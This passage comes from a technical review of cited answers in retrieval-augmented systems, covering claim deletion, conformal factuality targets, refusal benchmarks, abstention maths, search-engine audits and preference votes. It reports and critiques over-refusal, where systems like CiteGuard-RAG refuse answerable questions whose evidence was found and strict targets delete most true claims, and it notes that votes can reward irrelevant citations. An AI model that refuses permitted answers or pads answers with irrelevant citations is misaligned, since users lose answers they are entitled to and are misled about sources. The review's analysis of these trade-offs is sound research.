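Coverage was 2.4 points lower without the draft. The model wrote the draft with all five passages in view, so the drop doesn't measure the value of the model's memory. The model seems to find different facts when it reads the passages together than when it reads them one at a time.

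Deleting unsupported sentences had almost no effect on coverage, possibly because the model receives the original passages again in the final step and could restore a fact that the checker had wrongly removed. The improvement in citations is probably somewhat inflated, because the system filters its sentences with TRUE, the entailment model that ALCE also uses for scoring.

The results were less favorable on ELI5, the set of open-ended questions from Reddit. For all five models tested, coverage was 1.4 to 2.2 points lower than for ordinary cited answers, a relative loss of 12–17%. Some of that content was rightly removed, since the retrieved passages contain few of the facts in ELI5's reference answers.

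Reading passages one at a time can also discard useful evidence. In a question with several steps, a passage may supply one necessary fact without answering the question by itself. On MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps, Llama-3-8B's coverage fell from 12.2% to 8.4%. Coverage also fell for one other model but rose for the remaining three.

### Checkers disagree about what to delete

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audited 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool with two checkers. MiniCheck, a model built to check claims, flagged 28.8% as unsupported, while a general language model flagged 11.0%. Both checkers flagged only 8.7%. A system that deleted whatever MiniCheck flagged would remove many claims that the other checker would keep. The audit treats neither checker as authoritative, so it's unclear how many of these deletions would be mistakes.

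A larger checking model isn't necessarily better. On 200 ASQA questions, Qian and colleagues got nearly the same coverage with their entailment model (36.9%) as with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 (37.0%). When Llama-3-8B checked its own sentences, coverage was 35.8% and citation F1 fell from 80.1 to 73.0. A model may be poor at checking claims it has just generated because it already rated them as plausible.

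### Deleting claims to reach a target

Most checkers give each claim a score, so developers have to choose a cutoff. Conformal factuality is a statistical method for choosing one so that a target share of answers, such as 95%, contains no unsupported claims. It needs a set of n calibration questions with labels showing which claims in the answers have support. For each question, the software records the highest score of any unsupported claim. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position k as the cutoff:

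k = (n + 1) × target, rounded up.

With 30 calibration questions, k is 25 for a target of 80% and 30 for a target of 95%. At 95%, the cutoff is the highest score that any unsupported claim received in the set, so one high-scoring unsupported claim can cause the system to delete many supported ones.

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measured how much this deletes. The study used 60 questions from each of three datasets and let the model run up to three searches per question. The table shows GPT-6 Luna's results on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches.

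| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Remaining answers that are fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 78.1% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% |
| 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |

The method counts an empty answer as fully supported, since it contains no unsupported claims. Counted this way, about 98% of answers were fully supported at the 95% target. But only about 15% of questions received an answer that was both fully supported and not empty, compared with 65% when nothing was deleted. The loss was smaller on TriviaQA, where 51.2% of answers still had some content at the same target. In an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the 95% target left between 4% and 31% of claims in place, depending on the model and dataset.

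Much of this loss seems to come from how the system scores claims. Rehman and Yeh multiplied each passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, and used the highest result as the claim's score. This score can miss errors, because a claim with the wrong date can be very similar to a passage with the right one. About 76% of GPT-6 Luna's claims on Natural Questions had support before deletion, so a perfect checker would have removed only 24%. At the 95% target, the system removed 89%, including roughly seven in eight of the supported claims.

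Better scoring would help, but strict factuality targets still remove many true claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that few true claims survived at high targets with any of the scoring methods they compared, including entailment models. Failed retrieval could not explain this, because they gave their models reference texts chosen to contain what the answer needed.

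The share of fully factual answers can also fall below the target when the calibration data doesn't match actual use. This could happen when Chen and colleagues calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and tested on those of a smaller model. The share fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back up to the target, but left many more answers empty.

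*Factuality on Demand* (2026) trained a model to leave out the details it was least sure of as it wrote, rather than deleting them after drafting. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of its answers contained only verified facts, compared with none of the baselines' answers.

### Refusing although the search found the evidence

Barua, Hong and colleagues built *CiteGuard-RAG* (2026) for legal documents, where they considered a refusal safer than an unsupported answer. Every sentence must cite a retrieved chunk of text and either share at least 10% of its words with that chunk or score at least 0.40 for similarity in meaning. If any sentence fails, the model rewrites the whole answer once. If the second answer also fails, the system replies that the document doesn't contain enough information.

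| Documents | Questions | Search found the evidence | False refusals | Correct refusals of unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing law | 150 | 99.1% | 1.8% | 96.4% |
| Privacy policies (PrivacyQA) | 200 | 93.4% | 18.7% | 76.5% |
| Contracts (CUAD) | 50 | 100% | 56.0% | 92.0% |

The housing-law result is probably optimistic, because Barua and colleagues also used those questions to choose the best settings. The other two rows are a better guide to how the system would perform on new documents.

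Poor retrieval can't explain most of the false refusals. The percentages for PrivacyQA are consistent with 166 answerable questions, with the search missing the evidence for 11 and the system refusing 31. At least 20 refusals therefore came after the search had found the evidence. On CUAD, the search found the relevant clause every time, but the system refused more than half of the answerable questions. Some clauses may not have reached the model, because the system retrieves eight chunks but passes on at most four. Barua and colleagues attribute the CUAD refusals mainly to the task, which is to identify contract clauses rather than answer ordinary questions.

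The check is quite lenient. If a law requires 60 days' notice, a sentence that says 30 days would share enough words with the law's text to pass, so a system that refuses too often can still let errors through.

Barua and colleagues report that without the check, the share of correct, grounded answers on housing law fell from 98.3% to 8.7%. The check led to a second attempt on only 0.9% of questions, so it alone can't plausibly explain the drop. Turning it off probably changed something else, such as how the system handled citations.

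### Whether models refuse at the right times

A model can also refuse on its own, before any checker reviews a draft. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues tested this ability in over 30 models with *RefusalBench* (2025). They took questions that leading models had answered correctly and damaged the question or the evidence in one of 176 ways. For example, they might add a conflicting figure for a company's revenue, or ask for a city's average income when the text gives only two people's salaries.

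Each type of damage came in three strengths. At the lowest, a careful reader could still answer the question, so refusing counted as a false refusal. At the other two, the model was expected to refuse and choose the right reason from a list.

Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy with a single document, at 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with several documents, at 47.4%. These scores understate how often the models refused when they should have, because a refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure. Models often gave missing information as the reason when the real problem was an ambiguity or a mismatch in detail. A wrong reason matters if the system uses it to decide whether to search again or ask the user to clarify, but otherwise the refusal still prevents a wrong answer.

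Given a single document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused over 60% of those it should have answered. Across models, the rates of these two errors had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made fewer of one tended to make more of the other. The 60% would probably be lower in ordinary use, since even the answerable questions in this test had a slight defect.

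All of these models are old, and newer ones may do better. Neither more parameters nor longer reasoning reliably helped them. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point. Training on human preferences did help a family of open models, which suggests that developers can teach the skill. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found the same tension as Muhamed and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained on every question with contradictory evidence, but it also tended to refuse answerable questions.

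### Sufficient evidence as a signal

Judging a refusal requires knowing whether the evidence was sufficient to answer the question. Joren and colleagues automated this check by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the question and the passages, but no reference answer. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It also labeled the evidence insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions they tested, although all the tested questions were labeled answerable in the dataset. Some refusals counted as false on such datasets may therefore be correct.

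Retrieval made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is intended, since retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient.

The models also gave many correct answers, sometimes by combining information from the passages with what they already knew. For example, one question was about the role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their television roles. A strict claim checker would delete the correct answer because half of it came from the model's memory.

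Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, rather than having it refuse whenever evidence was insufficient. The model answered only when the combined score passed an adjustable cutoff. In the best case, Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, this improved accuracy by more than 10 points over using the model's confidence alone at the same answer rate. It made no difference on MuSiQue, where the same model got only 18.4% of answers right overall.

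They also tried training models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer. The trained models often gave more correct answers, but still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Developers still use this kind of training. In *FinRAG-12B* (2026), which describes a question-answering model for banks, 22% of the training examples teach the model to say that it doesn't know when the retrieved text is on topic but insufficient to answer the question.

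A sufficiency check doesn't protect against misleading passages, because sufficient evidence can still be false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on such passages and found that telling them to abstain didn't solve the problem. Nothing in the passage reveals the error, so the model would have to detect a conflict with what it learned in training.

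### When refusing pays

Whether a refusal is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal is worth 0 and an error costs c. If the answer has a probability p of being right, its expected value is

p − c(1 − p).

Answering has a positive expected value when p > c/(1 + c), where p is the chance that the answer is right and c is the harm of an error divided by the benefit of a correct answer. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good (c = 1), the system should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. If an error does four times as much harm (c = 4), it should answer only when that chance is above 80%.

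*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting the same rule into the instructions for tests. The model would be told to answer only if its confidence is above t, and would lose t/(1 − t) points for an error. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold matters because the best choice between answering and refusing depends on the penalty for an error.

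GopherCite, the 2022 system mentioned earlier for its exact quotations, wrote many candidate answers to each question, scored them with a model trained on human preferences and kept the best one. If that answer scored below a fixed cutoff, the system replied "I don't know". *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* reports that when GopherCite answered all of a set of 115 factual questions, people judged 80% of its answers plausible and supported. When it answered only the 70% of questions whose answers scored highest, the share rose to about 90%. On 121 questions from ELI5, the same change raised the share from 67% to about 80%.

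The table applies the decision rule to these results. It gives the average value per question, treating a plausible and supported answer as correct.

| Questions | Cost of an error | Answer everything | Refuse 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Factual | 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| ELI5 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| ELI5 | 4 | −0.65 | 0.00 |

On the factual questions, refusing 30% is a small loss when c = 1 and a large gain when c = 4. The answers that GopherCite withheld would have been right about 57% of the time, which is above the 50% threshold for c = 1 but below the 80% threshold for c = 4. On ELI5, the withheld answers would have been right only about 37% of the time, so refusing is a gain at both values of c. The samples are small, and the loss of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The calculation also ignores that a supported answer can be false.

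The same rule can help choose a target for deleting claims. The next table uses Rehman and Yeh's results for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions. It counts a fully supported answer as correct, an answer with any unsupported claim as an error, and an empty answer as a refusal.

| Target | Value per question, c = 1 | Value per question, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0.31 | −0.73 |
| 80% | 0.44 | −0.08 |
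| 90% | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The 95% target is worse than no deletion when c = 1 and much better when c = 4, but it's never the best choice here. Even when errors count four times as much, the 90% target does slightly better because it leaves three times as many answers. When c = 1, the 80% target beats no deletion, since removing one unsupported claim can save the rest of an answer that a refusal would discard. These figures probably overstate the benefit of deletion, because they count an answer as correct even if the deleted claim was the one the user needed.

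The value of a refusal also varies. If it points the reader to the right document or person, it may have a positive value r, and the threshold for answering rises to (c + r)/(1 + c). With c = 1 and r = 0.3, the system should answer only when it is more than 65% likely to be right. A refusal may have negative value for someone who has no other source and must decide immediately, which lowers the threshold.

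## Commercial search systems and user preference votes

A widely cited claim that answers with accurate citations are less useful comes from an audit of commercial products. In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, and 34 trained crowd workers rated them. The 1,450 queries included Google searches, Reddit questions, how-to searches, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The workers nevertheless rated the answers' perceived utility at an average of 4.50 out of 5.

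The engine with the most accurate citations had the lowest utility rating, and the one with the least accurate citations had the highest. The last column of the table gives the BLEU similarity between each engine's sentences and the passages that supported them.

| Engine | Citation precision | Citation recall | Perceived utility | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
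| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of r = −0.96 between citation precision and perceived utility, and describe it as a sign of a trade-off between staying faithful to sources and writing freely.

### A correlation with four data points

Despite the 1,450 queries, the correlation has only four data points, one for each engine. If p is an engine's citation precision and u its utility, and p̄ and ū are the averages over the four engines, then

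r = Σ(p − p̄)(u − ū) / √( Σ(p − p̄)² · Σ(u − ū)² ).

The averages are 74.45 and 4.50, so r = −3.77 / √(353.3 × 0.044) = −0.955. This matches the published figure, allowing for rounding.

Fisher's method gives a confidence interval for the correlation of r = −0.96 across the four engines. It converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is −1.95 here, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), which is 1 for four engines. The 95% interval for z runs from −3.91 to 0.01, which converts back to about −0.999 to +0.01 for r. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a nearly perfect trade-off to none. Fisher's method is only approximate with so few points, and an exact test gives p = 0.04. Both calculations treat the four engines as a random sample of search engines, although they were not chosen at random.

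The difference in utility is also small, with the four averages spanning 0.28 points on a five-point scale. A straight line through them drops by about 0.1 points for every additional ten percentage points of citation precision. The gap between Bing Chat and YouChat is unlikely to be chance, because with this many ratings its standard error would be only about 0.05 even if the ratings varied as much as the scale allows. The raters preferred YouChat's answers, but the audit can't show that citation precision was the reason.

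With only four engines, removing one can reverse a correlation. The correlation between citation recall and utility is −0.53 across all four engines, but +0.96 without YouChat. Someone who had audited only the other three could have concluded that fuller citation makes answers more useful.

Liu and colleagues also write that "the responses that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations", but averages for whole engines don't establish this for individual responses. Across the 12 sets of queries, the sets on which an engine had higher citation precision instead tended to be those on which it had higher utility, with correlations of +0.25 for Bing Chat, +0.37 for NeevaAI, +0.68 for YouChat and +0.77 for perplexity.ai. For example, YouChat's citation precision was 50.0% and its utility 4.54 on debate questions, compared with 75.7% and 4.77 on Google searches with a short answer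 in a Wikipedia paragraph.

Easy questions probably raise both scores, so there could still be a trade-off between the scores when comparing answers to the same question. A better test would compare the engines' answers query by query, which is possible because Liu and colleagues released their annotations.

### What else differed between the engines

The four engines searched the web separately, so some may have had better passages to work with. Search products can draw on very different sources. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) describes an audit by Grossman and colleagues that ran 11,500 queries through Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews (the generated answers above the search results) and its Gemini chatbot. Their sets of sources overlapped by less than 0.2 on average, where 1 means identical sets. If one company's products overlap this little, engines from four companies in 2023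 could easily have differed as much.

NeevaAI's averages also leave out the 22.7% of queries that it declined to answer. If each of those queries received the lowest possible rating, its utility would fall from 4.48 to 3.69 and the correlation would shrink from −0.96 to −0.13. This scoring is too harsh, since NeevaAI's users still saw ordinary search results, but it shows how much the correlation depends on how abstentions are counted.

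The engines also used different language models and instructions. A model that writes clear, direct answers could get high utility ratings regardless of how well it cites. Most of the text raters saw from YouChat lacked an adequate source, since its citations fully supported only 11.1% of its sentences.

Raters judged utility before they saw any citations, so their scores can't reflect whether the citations made an answer look cluttered or well researched. Any link between citation precision and utility must come from the text itself.

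*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) raises the separate concern that studies of citation quality don't test whether an engine would cite the same sources if asked again. Liu and colleagues saved one response per query. Random variation in the sources cited should mostly cancel out over their 1,450 queries, though it could matter for individual examples.

### The evidence for copying

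Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. A copied sentence is nearly always supported by its source, but it may not answer the question. The similarity scores in the table fit the first of these claims, since engines that copied more had higher citation precision (r = 0.80).

This correlation also has only four data points, and it is −0.41 without Bing Chat, which scored highest on both measures. The similarity scores cover only statements with at least partial support, so they leave out most of what YouChat wrote.

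Their example is more persuasive. One All Souls question asks whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Search results for it are mostly about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied statements from those pages. Its citations were accurate, but the answer was about the wrong kind of evolution. Copying from a page about society could have produced a good answer, so copying alone didn't cause the failure. Bing Chat needed either better search results or to be allowed to write something the pages didn't say.

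If copying makes Bing Chat's answers less useful, Bing Chat should do worst on questions that no single page answers. The ratings partly fit this prediction. Its utility rating averaged 0.35 points below YouChat's across the five sets of essay, debate, Reddit and how-to questions, and 0.21 points below across the seven sets of Google searches. The controlled reader study by Worledge and colleagues is better evidence that close copying makes answers less useful, because its quoted and freer versions drew on the same quotations.

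### Whether voters notice support

Public votes offer far more data than an audit of four engines. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website where people type in a question, see answers from two anonymous search systems and vote for the better one. Between March and May 2025, they collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. The site had 11,650 users in 136 countries.

To find out what voters liked, they extended the Bradley–Terry model described earlier by adding β·d to the difference in strength between the two systems. The variable d is the scaled difference between the two answers on some feature, such as the number of citations, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. With β = 0.29, a one-unit difference raises the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 57%.

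Users preferred answers with more citations (β = 0.209) and longer answers (β = 0.334). For about 780 conversations, a Gemini model compared each claim with the page it cited. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so users seem to have preferred both to about the same degree. The coefficient for citations that contradicted the claim was not statistically significant.

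Length may explain part of this result. Longer answers usually have more citations of every kind, and Miroyan and colleagues don't mention controlling for length when they describe this step. Some of the citations labeled irrelevant may also have been fairly close to the claim. The examples the researchers examined included invented connections and loosely related sources, but also inferences that differed only subtly from the page.

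Miroyan and colleagues describe their results as correlations and call for controlled experiments. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, had already run one on a closely related question. They showed AI Overviews on nine topics to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Some participants saw reference links and others saw the same text without them. The links were randomly valid or invalid, and the invalid ones were either broken or invented.

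Reference links increased both trust in the answer and willingness to share it, and invalid links increased them as much as valid ones. Because the text was the same, the links must have caused the increase. The effect was statistically significant for three of the nine topics (inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of police), but not for the other six, which included vaccines and gun control. Trust isn't the same as usefulness, but the experiment makes it more plausible that Search Arena's voters were responding to the mere presence of citations.

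### Researchers pay more attention to attribution

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected similar votes from people who were better able to judge the sources. In the first phase, 102 researchers, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training, cast 20,832 votes on answers to questions about scientific literature. Both models in a pair received the same 30 excerpts from papers, so differences in search can't explain why one answer won.

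These voters did distinguish between good and bad citations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim had one of −0.154. The number of citations hardly mattered (0.039). Length had a coefficient of 0.141, which is lower than in Search Arena but almost as high as the one for supporting citations.

If the correlations are causal, a system that reduced irrelevant citations by one unit and changed nothing else would get 43% of the votes against its unfiltered version in Search Arena, but 54% in SciArena. Developers also train models on preference data, so a model trained on votes from the general public could learn to add irrelevant citations.

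### More sources, fewer repeated citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons in August 2026, leaving out ties and pairs in which either answer had no citations. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

D = −Σ s_k · log₂ s_k,

where s_k is the share of an answer's citations that go to source k. An answer that cites only one paper has a diversity of 0, however often it cites it. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and so does one that cites the same four papers three times each.

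Their statistical model controls for length and for how much content an answer has that the other lacks. It also allows results to differ between models, pairs of models and types of question. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.78 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 3.51). The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.55 points (1.75 to 5.34).

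Zhao and colleagues had found a slight preference for more citations in votes from the same site. The results can differ because, when source diversity is held constant, extra citations mostly repeat the same sources. Voters may therefore dislike the repetition rather than the citations themselves. This could slightly disadvantage systems that must cite a source after every sentence, since an answer based on a few documents will cite the same ones many times. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether sources supported the claims citing them, so they can't say whether the citations that voters disliked were accurate.

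The same pattern appeared in 169 comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA, with larger effects of 11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for the number of citations. All of those comparisons were between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis had no separate term for which model wrote the answer. If one model consistently cites more diverse sources and is also better for other reasons, the estimated effects of citations may include those other advantages.

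### Why the voting studies disagree

The table summarizes the designs and results. The Search Arena and SciArena coefficients are on the Bradley–Terry scale, while those from Hou and colleagues are changes in the chance of winning.

| | Search Arena | SciArena | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | General public | Researchers | Researchers (SciArena votes) |
| Sources | Each system ran its own search | Same excerpts for both models | Same excerpts for both models |
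| More citations | +0.209 | +0.039 | −3.55 points |
| More supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 | Not measured |
| More irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) | Not measured |
| Longer answer | +0.334 | +0.141 | −1.21 points (not significant) |

The most obvious difference between SciArena and Search Arena is that SciArena's voters are researchers and Search Arena's are members of the public. A researcher may recognize a cited paper and know that it doesn't say what the answer claims, whereas a member of the public would have to open the page and read it. Agreement was also higher in SciArena, where a second researcher made the same choice as the first 82% of the time. In a check of 100 Search Arena votes, experts agreed with the users 68% of the time when ties were left out.

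SciArena and Search Arena also received different questions. SciArena's users wanted help with scientific literature, where the references are part of the answer. In Search Arena, 19.3% of prompts were factual lookups, and many others asked for recommendations, analysis or creative writing. Answer length affected votes less than half as much on factual lookups as on prompts overall (0.156 compared with 0.334), so a constraint that shortens answers would probably lose fewer votes on factual lookups.

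Each system in Search Arena also found its own sources. A system with better search could find more pages to cite and also write a better answer, so some of the preference attributed to the number of citations would be due to the better answer. SciArena avoids this by giving both models the same excerpts. It also converts answers to plain text so that formatting doesn't affect the vote.

SciArena and Hou and colleagues used votes from the same researchers, so the controls explain the remaining disagreement over the number of citations. Voters in both of Hou and colleagues' datasets could access the cited sources but may not have read them.

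Replacing voters with model judges would not solve these problems. In the SciArena comparisons, three of the four open models that Hou and colleagues tested preferred longer answers, by 9 to 11 points per standard deviation, whereas the researchers had no significant preference. The models didn't have the sources either, so they couldn't check whether the answers were supported. The best judge that Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Newer models may do better, especially if they can read the cited papers.

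### Telling readers which answer has sources

If readers overlook support because it's hard to see, pointing it out should change their choices. Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested this in *Trust Me on This* by showing 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to 30 queries and asking which answer they trusted more. One answer in each pair used relevant passages that covered the question well. The other came from the model's memory alone for 20 of the queries, and covered only one aspect of the topic for the remaining ten.

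Participants then saw the same pair again with explanations. These listed or linked the passages supporting the better answer, and stated that the weaker one had no traceable sources or had left something out.

Without explanations, participants trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 judgments, though the other 216 include judgments with no preference. With explanations, the number rose to 165. Participants' comments suggest why it didn't rise further. Some preferred an answer with practical advice or specific examples, whether or not it had sources. Others thought sources were unnecessary for matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

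The effect of explanations would probably be smaller in a real product. The same people judged each pair twice in a row, and the second time they saw a message explaining what was wrong with one of the answers, which made it fairly obvious which answer the researchers considered better. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because six participants completed every set of questions and so provided 180 of the 300 judgments.

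For a developer, the 84 judgments may matter more than the 165. Grounding gave the better answers little visible advantage when readers saw only the text. A strict system may need to show readers the benefit of its constraint, for example by marking supported sentences. Otherwise, they may notice only that its answers are shorter or less direct.

### Recent audits

Newer audits of commercial products cover many more answers than the 2023 study, but they tend to measure whether citations support the answers and not whether the answers are useful. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 98,020 claims in March and April 2026 and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. That looks much better than the 2023 result, in which citations failed to fully support nearly half of all sentences, but the two audits used different products and units. The new audit also covers when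 overviews appear, the quality of their sources and their effect on publishers, but it doesn't report how useful readers found the overviews.

*Scoring With the Engine* also describes a study by Strauss and colleagues (2025) of roughly 14,000 conversations with search-enabled models. The study compared the pages the models appeared to visit with the pages they cited, and found a large gap that varied by model. An audit that checks only cited pages can therefore miss sources that influenced the answer. The user study of references mentioned earlier is one of the few to cover both accuracy and satisfaction.

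Miroyan and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by testing Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in a general chatbot arena. They hid the citations so that voters couldn't tell which version had searched. The version with search won 143 votes and the one without won 156, with 245 ties. Voters preferred the version with search for factual lookups (p = 0.012), and there were signs that they preferred the one without it for tasks such as rewriting text (p = 0.077).

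Access to evidence therefore didn't make the answers noticeably less appealing overall, even to people who hadn't come to the site for search. But the model could still use its memory as well as the pages it found, so the test measured the effect of adding evidence, not of restricting the model to it. The same arena could measure the effect of the restriction by giving the same passages to two versions of one model, one limited to the passages and one also free to use its memory, and checking whether each answer is supported as well as counting votes.

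## Comparing systems at the same level of copying

Systems that copy more from their evidence tend to score higher on support. A higher score may therefore mean that a system handles its evidence better, or only that it copies more. To tell which, researchers need to know how much each system copies and what score that amount of copying would produce by itself.

### Measuring how much an answer copies

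The usual measures come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, who designed them for news summaries. Software goes through the summary and marks the longest run of words at each point that also appears in the article. If |f| is the length of a copied run and |S| the number of words in the summary, then

copied share = Σ |f| / |S|

density = Σ |f|² / |S|.

Grusky and colleagues call the share of words that are copied "coverage", but it is unrelated to answer coverage. Density is the average length of the copied run that each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. A ten-word summary with copied runs of three and four words has a copied share of 0.7 and a density of 2.5.

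A third measure is the share of word sequences of a given length that don't appear in the source. The table shows all three measures for the earlier question about Jupiter's largest moon, with punctuation ignored.

| Answer | Copied share | Density | New word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both passages copied in full | 100% | 27 | 0% |
| "Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, is 5,268 km across." | 75% | 1.25 | 71% |

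The second answer is clearly not a copy, but three-quarters of its words count as copied because even a single shared word, such as "is", counts. The share of new word sequences depends just as much on the sequence length chosen. In the human-written summaries of *Multi-News* (2019), 17.8% of single words were new, compared with 82.3% of four-word sequences. Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same measure.

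These measures also place copying on a continuous scale, whereas Worledge and colleagues divide answers into distinct kinds. A paraphrased answer and an entailed one can contain the same share of copied words.

### The faithfulness curve

Suppose a baseline copies 60% of its words from the source and scores 80 for faithfulness, which measures how much of its output the source supports. A new system copies 80% and scores 88. A control that also copies 80%, but has no special method for staying faithful, scores 90. The extra copying alone raises the score by 10 points, so the new method lowers it by 2.

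Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, built such controls for text summarization:

1. They sorted the training examples by how much each human-written summary copied from its article, and split them into four groups.
2. They trained the same model, BART, separately on each group.
3. Three annotators judged whether the article supported each summary, for 200 summaries per model.
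4. They plotted the four models' faithfulness against their copied share and joined the points.

A new system gets credit only for the distance by which it lies above this curve, which they call effective faithfulness.

On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, the four controls copied 50%, 61%, 74% and 87% of their words and had faithfulness scores of 71.8, 79.5, 86.7 and 89.2. The table compares other systems with the curve formed by joining neighboring controls with straight lines. Loss Truncation drops the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict. DAE training uses only the words that an automatic checker marks as supported.

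| System | Copied share | Faithfulness | Control at the same copied share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation and DAE training beat ordinary training by three to four points, but neither beat a control that copied as much. On the second dataset, how-to articles from WikiHow, DAE training scored slightly above the curve and Loss Truncation below it. Ordinary training was an easy baseline to beat because it scored below the curve on both datasets.

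With 200 summaries per system, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points. The two methods therefore show no clear gain after accounting for copying, but their small negative differences don't show that they did harm. The selector's lead is also weak evidence by itself, though it was above the curve on both datasets. The WikiHow figures are harder to use because one of the published tables seems to have its columns swapped.

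The selector is Ladhak and colleagues' own system. All four controls summarize the article, a classifier trained on the human judgments labels each summary as faithful or not, and the system returns the one labeled faithful that copies least. When the researchers replaced the classifier with the human judgments, faithfulness rose to 98.0 with a copied share of 63.6%. That faithfulness score is somewhat inflated because they used the same judgments to choose and score the summaries. Still, at least one of the four summaries was nearly always faithful, so the difficulty was in recognizing it.

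### Varying how much one model copies

Training four controls is expensive, and it needs training summaries that vary in how much they copy. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, instead changed how much a single trained model copied as it wrote. They multiplied the probability of a summary by a penalty for each copied run f:

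penalty = 2^(−|f|² / h²).

With h = 4, a copied run of four words halves the probability, and a run of eight words cuts it to a sixteenth. Two separate runs of four words cut it only to a quarter, so the penalty falls mainly on long copied passages. Dividing by the penalty, instead of multiplying by it, rewards copying.

They measured rewording with a score called MINT, which is 0% for a summary copied in order from the source and rises as the overlap falls. For each setting, annotators judged one random sentence from each of 600 summaries. The table shows results for a BART model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

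| Setting | MINT | Supported sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying | 9.7% | 94.8% |
| No adjustment | 17.6% | 91.2% |
| Mild penalty (h = 4) | 43.5% | 87.0% |
| Strong penalty (h = 2) | 70.8% | 76.7% |

The mild penalty raised MINT by 26 points and lowered support by only 4. Moving from the mild to the strong penalty raised MINT by about as much again but lowered support by 10. Annotators judged the summaries with the mild penalty more informative in 46.5% of comparisons and less informative in 36.5%. A model that copies long passages by default can apparently reword a lot before support falls much.

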